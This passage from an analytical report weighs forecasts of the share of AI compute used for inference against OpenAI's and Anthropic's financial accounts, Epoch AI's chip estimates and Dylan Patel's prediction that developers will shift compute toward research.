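The evidence from 2026 favours Barclays' view. Li's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could so do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. This is a large efficiency gain of the kind McKinsey had in mind, but it has not left chips idle. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

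Much of the new demand comes from programming. JLL warned that growth in inference depended on applications "that don't yet exist at scale", but coding agents have since reached that scale. ABI Research expects code generation to become the largest inference workload in 2027 and to use 23.6 of 46 gigawatts by 2035. Yet ABI also gives the latest crossover date of the six forecasts, because it expects training to grow to more than 35 gigawatts and inference to accelerate only from 2030.

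### Where the two-thirds figure comes from

Deloitte wrote in late 2025 that inference would make up roughly two thirds of all compute in 2026, up from a third in 2023 and half in 2025. It cites only *Scaling AI without breaking the grid*, a January 2025 World Economic Forum article by Rodrigo Liang, for these shares. Liang is the chief executive of SambaNova, which Deloitte lists among the designers of inference chips.

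Liang wrote that training had outweighed inference by about 2 to 1 in 2023, which makes inference one third of the total, the share Deloitte gives. For 2025 he referred to "an emerging consensus" that the two would be roughly equal, but he named no one who shared it. He predicted this in the first days of the year, and Deloitte repeated it near the end of the year as if it had happened. Liang gave no figure for 2026 and wrote only that inference would dominate "by an ever-widening margin".

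Deloitte may have calculated the two-thirds figure itself, but it doesn't show how. Extending Liang's numbers gives a lower share. If the ratio of inference to training doubled between 2023 and 2025 and kept growing at the same rate, inference would account for 59% of compute in 2026. For inference to reach two thirds that year, the ratio would have to double again in a single year.

Liang's article is also careless with numbers. Liang writes that a rack of Nvidia GPUs consumes up to 120 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 5 kilowatts, while McKinsey puts a training rack at 100 to 200 kilowatts. Liang probably meant 120 kilowatts, which is 24 times as much. The error doesn't affect the shares, but it is a reason not to use the article as a source of data.

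In 2026 Activant Capital, an investment firm, stated as fact that inference accounts for roughly two thirds of AI compute, up from one third in 2023. *Inference drives two-thirds of AI workloads, changing chip deployment* (Knight, 2026) attributes the figure to Positron AI, a maker of low-power inference servers. These shares match Deloitte's so closely that they are probably repetitions and shouldn't count as independent support. Activant also reports that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, has confirmed that more than half of its fleet serves inference. This is better evidence because CoreWeave can see at least part of what its customers do, but it covers only one company.

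Companies that sell inference hardware, like SambaNova and Positron, benefit when buyers believe that inference is overtaking training. Most of the other forecasters have commercial interests too. Futurum Group and ABI Research sell the full reports behind their headline figures, and ABI also advises AI suppliers. JLL and McKinsey have clients that build or lease data centres, and investors who trade chip shares read Barclays' research. These interests favour forecasts of rapid growth more than any particular crossover year. ABI's date is the least favourable to the inference companies it writes about, even though they are among its potential clients.

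### The case for a falling share

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis now expects inference's share of compute to fall at the leading AI developers, a prediction he called "very non-consensus" in *Dylan Patel*, a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said these companies have so far used 40% of their compute for inference, 50% for research and 10% for developing the models they release. In July 2023, he and Wong had put inference ahead of training "by multiple folds".

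By Patel's figures, a megawatt of compute costs a developer $10 million to $15 million a year and brings in $30 million to $40 million when it serves customers. At a cost of $13 million, a company that uses 40% of its compute for inference covers its whole compute bill once that 40% brings in $32.5 million per megawatt. If revenue doubled to $65 million per megawatt, 20% would be enough. Patel thinks executives and boards would put the freed compute into research because they expect a better model to earn more than extra sales of the current one.

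The interviewer doubted that shareholders would accept this. A company with 20 gigawatts that earned $100 billion per gigawatt would give up $200 billion in revenue by moving another tenth of its compute to training. Patel answered that "the only reason" to have so much inference compute is to pay for a larger training fleet. He also argued that the shift had begun about three months earlier, since Anthropic was adding compute faster than before while its revenue growth had levelled off. This is weak evidence, because Patel said in the same interview that developers were holding back their best models, which could slow revenue growth without any change in how they divide their compute.

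Inference could still grow greatly even if its share of compute fell. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, another interview from 2026, Patel predicted that inference would be a much bigger market than oil and that OpenAI and Anthropic would have more than 100 gigawatts between them by 2030. They began 2026 with just under 4 gigawatts, so a 40% share for inference would have been about 1.6 gigawatts. If they used only 20% of 100 gigawatts for inference, that would be 20 gigawatts, over twelve times as much. SemiAnalysis has its own commercial ties. It has institutional clients, and Patel says companies have donated more than $50 million of hardware for its benchmark.

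Patel's forecast covers a few developers, while the six forecasts in the table cover customers, clouds or the whole world, so both could be right for a while. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five leading developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic alone to take 40% to 50% of the compute added in 2027. If they took 45% and used 40% of that for inference, everyone else would have to use 58% of their new compute for inference to bring inference to half of all the compute added that year.

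## Does the compute that AI companies use match the forecasts?

OpenAI's accounts are the best check so far on the forecasts because they separate the cost of delivering products from the cost of developing them. In June 2026, the journalist Ed Zitron published figures from the company's audited statements in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the Financial Times verified the figures.

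| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |

Cost of revenue is the direct cost of delivering a product, which for an AI company includes much of its inference. If cost of revenue were all inference, and research and development were all training, inference's share would have been 25% in 2024 and 28% in 2025. Deloitte put inference at half of all computation in 2025.

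Neither line is purely compute, though. Research and development also includes salaries, share awards and data purchases, and cost of revenue includes card fees, customer support and perhaps the share of revenue that OpenAI owes Microsoft. Microsoft's own charges to OpenAI are closer to a compute bill. For 2025, Zitron lists $10.59 billion under research and development, $6.05 billion under cost of revenue and $0.53 billion under sales and marketing. If the cost-of-revenue charge is all inference, inference makes up 36% of the first two charges combined. But if Microsoft's revenue share were 20%, for example, and OpenAI booked it under cost of revenue, only $3.4 billion of the $6.05 billion would be compute, and inference's share would fall to 24%.

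### Where does the cost of free users go?

TechSpot reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, about 50 million of whom pay. Zitron's figures do not show where OpenAI books the cost of serving the rest. A company can treat free use as a way to win customers and book its cost under sales and marketing, which keeps it out of the gross margin (the share of revenue left after cost of revenue). Forum posts are weak evidence of what OpenAI does, but on Hacker News a user who runs an inference company called this the usual practice. Another replied that a company could assign part of the cost to research if free users' data helped improve its models.

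The published estimates disagree. *OpenAI*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, puts OpenAI's inference costs at $8.4 billion in 2025, more than the company's entire audited cost of revenue. It also gives a gross margin of 33%, while Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* calculates 43% from the audited figures. A 33% margin on $13.07 billion of revenue implies a cost of revenue of $8.8 billion, $1.3 billion more than OpenAI reported. Sacra may be counting free use that OpenAI books elsewhere, or its figures may come from early estimates that were too high.

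PitchBook's *Q2 2026 An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) counts the cost of serving free users in cost of revenue, so the 33% margin already reflects it. It estimates this cost at $2.9 billion for 910 million non-paying users, about $3 each. Microsoft's small sales and marketing charge fits PitchBook's view better, although other cloud companies could have served some of the free users.

Counting free use could raise inference's share substantially, but could not by itself make inference the larger part. Even if all sales and marketing spending in 2025 had gone to serving free users, inference would have been only 41% of the combined total. It would reach half only if about $6 billion of salaries and other non-compute costs were also removed from research and development.

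### Was the 2023 estimate too low?

SemiAnalysis's estimate of $694,444 a day comes to about $253 million a year. OpenAI's cost of revenue was ten times that in 2024 and thirty times that in 2025.

Growth in use can explain most of the difference. The 2023 model assumed 13 million daily users, each costing $19.50 a year. If between a quarter and a half of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users open it on a given day, it has 225 million to 450 million daily users, 17 to 35 times as many as the model assumed. Dividing the 2025 cost of revenue among them gives $17 to $33 per user. The comparison is rough because ChatGPT averaged fewer users than this in 2025, and cost of revenue also covers developers who pay to use the models in their own software.

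The 2023 assumptions could still be wrong even though the cost per user is similar. Sacra reports that OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023, compared with $2 and $10 for GPT-6.1 Sol in October 2026. Prices can move differently from costs, but a fall this large suggests that today's users get far more computation for the same money. The audited figures also begin in 2024, too late to test an estimate for February 2023, and an estimate half or twice as large would fit them about as well.

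### The cluster that mostly ran ChatGPT

In July 2024, The Information published figures that seem to contradict the accounts. Its source, a person with knowledge of the servers OpenAI rented from Microsoft, said the cluster had the equivalent of 350,000 A100 chips and that about 290,000 of them, or 83%, were running ChatGPT (quoted in Willison, 2024). From this, The Information estimated OpenAI's inference costs at $4 billion.

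The 290,000 chips are ten times the 28,936 in SemiAnalysis's model, which matches the tenfold rise in cost. At the model's price of $1 per chip per hour, they would cost $2.5 billion a year, close to the audited $2.65 billion for 2024. The $4 billion estimate implies a price of $1.57 and was probably too high, unless OpenAI records much of the cost of free use outside cost of revenue.

A company can use most of a cluster for inference but most of its total compute for research if the cluster is only part of that total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100s at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. Growth at a constant percentage rate would give about 217,000 in late July 2024. An A100 has about 32% of an H100's peak speed, so the whole cluster was equivalent to 110,000 H100s, about half of OpenAI's compute.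 The chips running ChatGPT would then account for 42% of OpenAI's compute. Their share would be higher if most of the growth came late in the year.

Differences in timing and units widen the gap further. The Information's source described one moment, while the accounts cover a year in which OpenAI's computing capacity nearly quadrupled. The accounts are also in dollars, so research's share includes researchers' salaries, which aren't spending on compute.

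### Epoch AI's estimates for five developers

Epoch AI's explorer, launched in September 2026, estimates the computing capacity that five developers have for research, training and inference combined. It converts each chip to H100-equivalents by comparing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second with an H100's. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that the figures come from Monte Carlo models, which draw each uncertain input many times from a range of plausible values to produce a median and a 90% interval.

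Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates OpenAI's compute mainly from its electrical power capacity, which the company disclosed as 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. The estimate assumes that OpenAI added Nvidia chips in the same mix that Nvidia was selling, then divides the added power by the amount each type of chip draws. This gives 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A separate calculation from reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gives a similar figure of 1.64 million.

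| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Main evidence | Research or inference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures | About half each |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Assumed share of Google's chips | No split given |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power | Mostly research and training, by spending |
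| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Assumed share of Meta's chips | No split given |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX's filings and data centre analysis | No split given |

The totals are more reliable for some developers than others. For DeepMind and Meta, Epoch AI had to guess how the parent company divides its chips between the AI lab and other uses such as advertising, and it calls its Meta share "vibe-sy". The Anthropic figure starts from an investor memo from OpenAI, a competitor. The memo put Anthropic's power at about three quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added capacity late in the year or used cheaper chips. The explorer also measures each developer's available capacity, so it counts idle chips in full.

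OpenAI is the only developer for which Epoch AI gives a numerical split, and the 2025 figures do not separate research from final training runs. Epoch AI previously found that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments. The even split for 2025 is hard to reconcile with the accounts, because it implies about $8 billion of compute for research and development, but Microsoft alone charged $10.59 billion under that heading. If that whole charge was for compute and the $16.3 billion total is right, inference accounted for at most 35% of compute spending.

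The even split may come from the same press reports as Sacra's inference figure, since subtracting $8.4 billion from $16.3 billion leaves $7.9 billion. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable*, an analysis of GPT-5's costs, assumed an inference share of 40%, the same as Dylan Patel's figure for the leading developers. The evidence probably can't narrow OpenAI's share for 2025 further than 35% to 50%.

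These figures probably leave out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI thinks those chips could amount to as much as 25% of OpenAI's own capacity. They are used only for inference, so if inference took up half of OpenAI's own capacity, counting them would raise its share to as much as 60%.

Spending plans for 2026 suggest that inference's share of compute spending is falling. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Sacra gives projected inference costs of $14.1 billion, which would be 28% of that total, down from 52% on the equivalent figures for 2025. The true fall could be much smaller, because the two projections may date from different months and demand has grown quickly. Still, the figures support Patel's prediction that developers will move compute into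 research, and 28% is far below the share of more than 70% that Barclays forecast for generative AI in 2026.

### What Anthropic's filings add

Anthropic's accounts, published in October 2026 before a planned stock market listing, combine training and serving costs in one line called compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total for the first half of the year, when revenue was $16.286 billion. Sacra's *Anthropic* reports $9.863 billion for the third quarter, against revenue of $16.956 billion. The compute used to serve customers therefore cost at most 58% of revenue that quarter.

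Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's compute bill rose by nearly 80% between the second and third quarters while revenue rose by 47%, and that the company returned to an operating loss. This would fit Patel's claim that Anthropic was moving compute into research, but there are other explanations. Anthropic blamed its lower margin mainly on $5 billion of short-term compute at higher prices, and it estimated that price cuts had reduced revenue by about $600 million.

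Anthropic and OpenAI also account for revenue differently, so comparing them line by line is risky. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud partners as revenue and books the partners' share as a sales and marketing expense. OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales as revenue.

### Why these splits do not settle the world total

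Most of the analysts' crossover dates are for all the world's data centres or for the cloud market, and the leading developers use only part of either. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if chips take three months to install, or about 12 million if they take six.

The medians for the five developers add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of 16 million. With the longer delay, they would be 51% of the world total, which overstates their share because the delay would also reduce the estimates for DeepMind and Meta. Epoch AI concluded that the five probably used less than half.

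The rest includes smaller developers, cloud customers, companies that host open-weight models, and the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements. Hosting open-weight models uses compute almost entirely for inference. Recommender systems use it for both training and inference. Meta, for example, trains its models on thousands of GPUs and then uses them to make trillions of recommendations a day. Epoch AI did not attempt a full breakdown of this group.

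Without that breakdown, inference could take more or less than half of the world's compute. Suppose the five developers have 38% of the world's compute and use 45% of it for inference. If everyone else used 40% for inference, the world share would be 42%. If everyone else used 80%, it would be 67%, about what Deloitte expected for 2026. The world share would reach half if everyone else used 53%.

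### When training consists of running the model

People could still disagree even with complete records of every chip, because developers run their models for many purposes besides serving customers. They use models to generate answers for reinforcement learning and synthetic data for training other models, and their staff use coding agents to build new systems.

A company with 100 units of compute might use 40 to serve customers, 30 to generate output for its own development work and 30 for other training. Its inference share is 40% if inference means serving customers and 70% if it means running a model. If 10 of the 30 development units run coding agents for staff, an analyst who counts those 10 as inference but treats reinforcement learning and synthetic data as training would get 50%, the point at which inference overtakes training.

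The broader share follows from the narrower one:

share spent running models = customer share + (1 − customer share) × fraction of development compute spent running models

If OpenAI split its compute evenly between serving users and development in 2025, and used a third of the development half to run models, then running models would account for 67% of its compute. If serving users took only the 28% shown in its accounts, the same assumption gives 52%. Different definitions of inference could therefore explain much of the gap between the forecasts and OpenAI's accounts, but OpenAI's published figures do not include the fraction of development compute used to run models.

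Even within reinforcement learning, generation's share of compute depends on whether it is measured in operations or chip time. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating it, so if the developer trains once on every token the model writes, generation is a quarter of the operations. But generation usually runs at a lower fraction of a chip's peak speed. If it performs operations at a third of the speed of training, it takes up half of the chip time. If the developer discards nine in ten answers before training, generation rises to 77% of the operations.

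Coding agents are also hard to classify. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, treats running research agents as inference, but a company would probably book that work as research and development. Sevilla reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. That is about 23 million tokens a second, or 2% of the 1.2 billion a second that Google said it was serving across its platforms. This was internal use if Meta ran its own models, but if Meta bought the tokens from another developer, that developer would count it as serving a customer.
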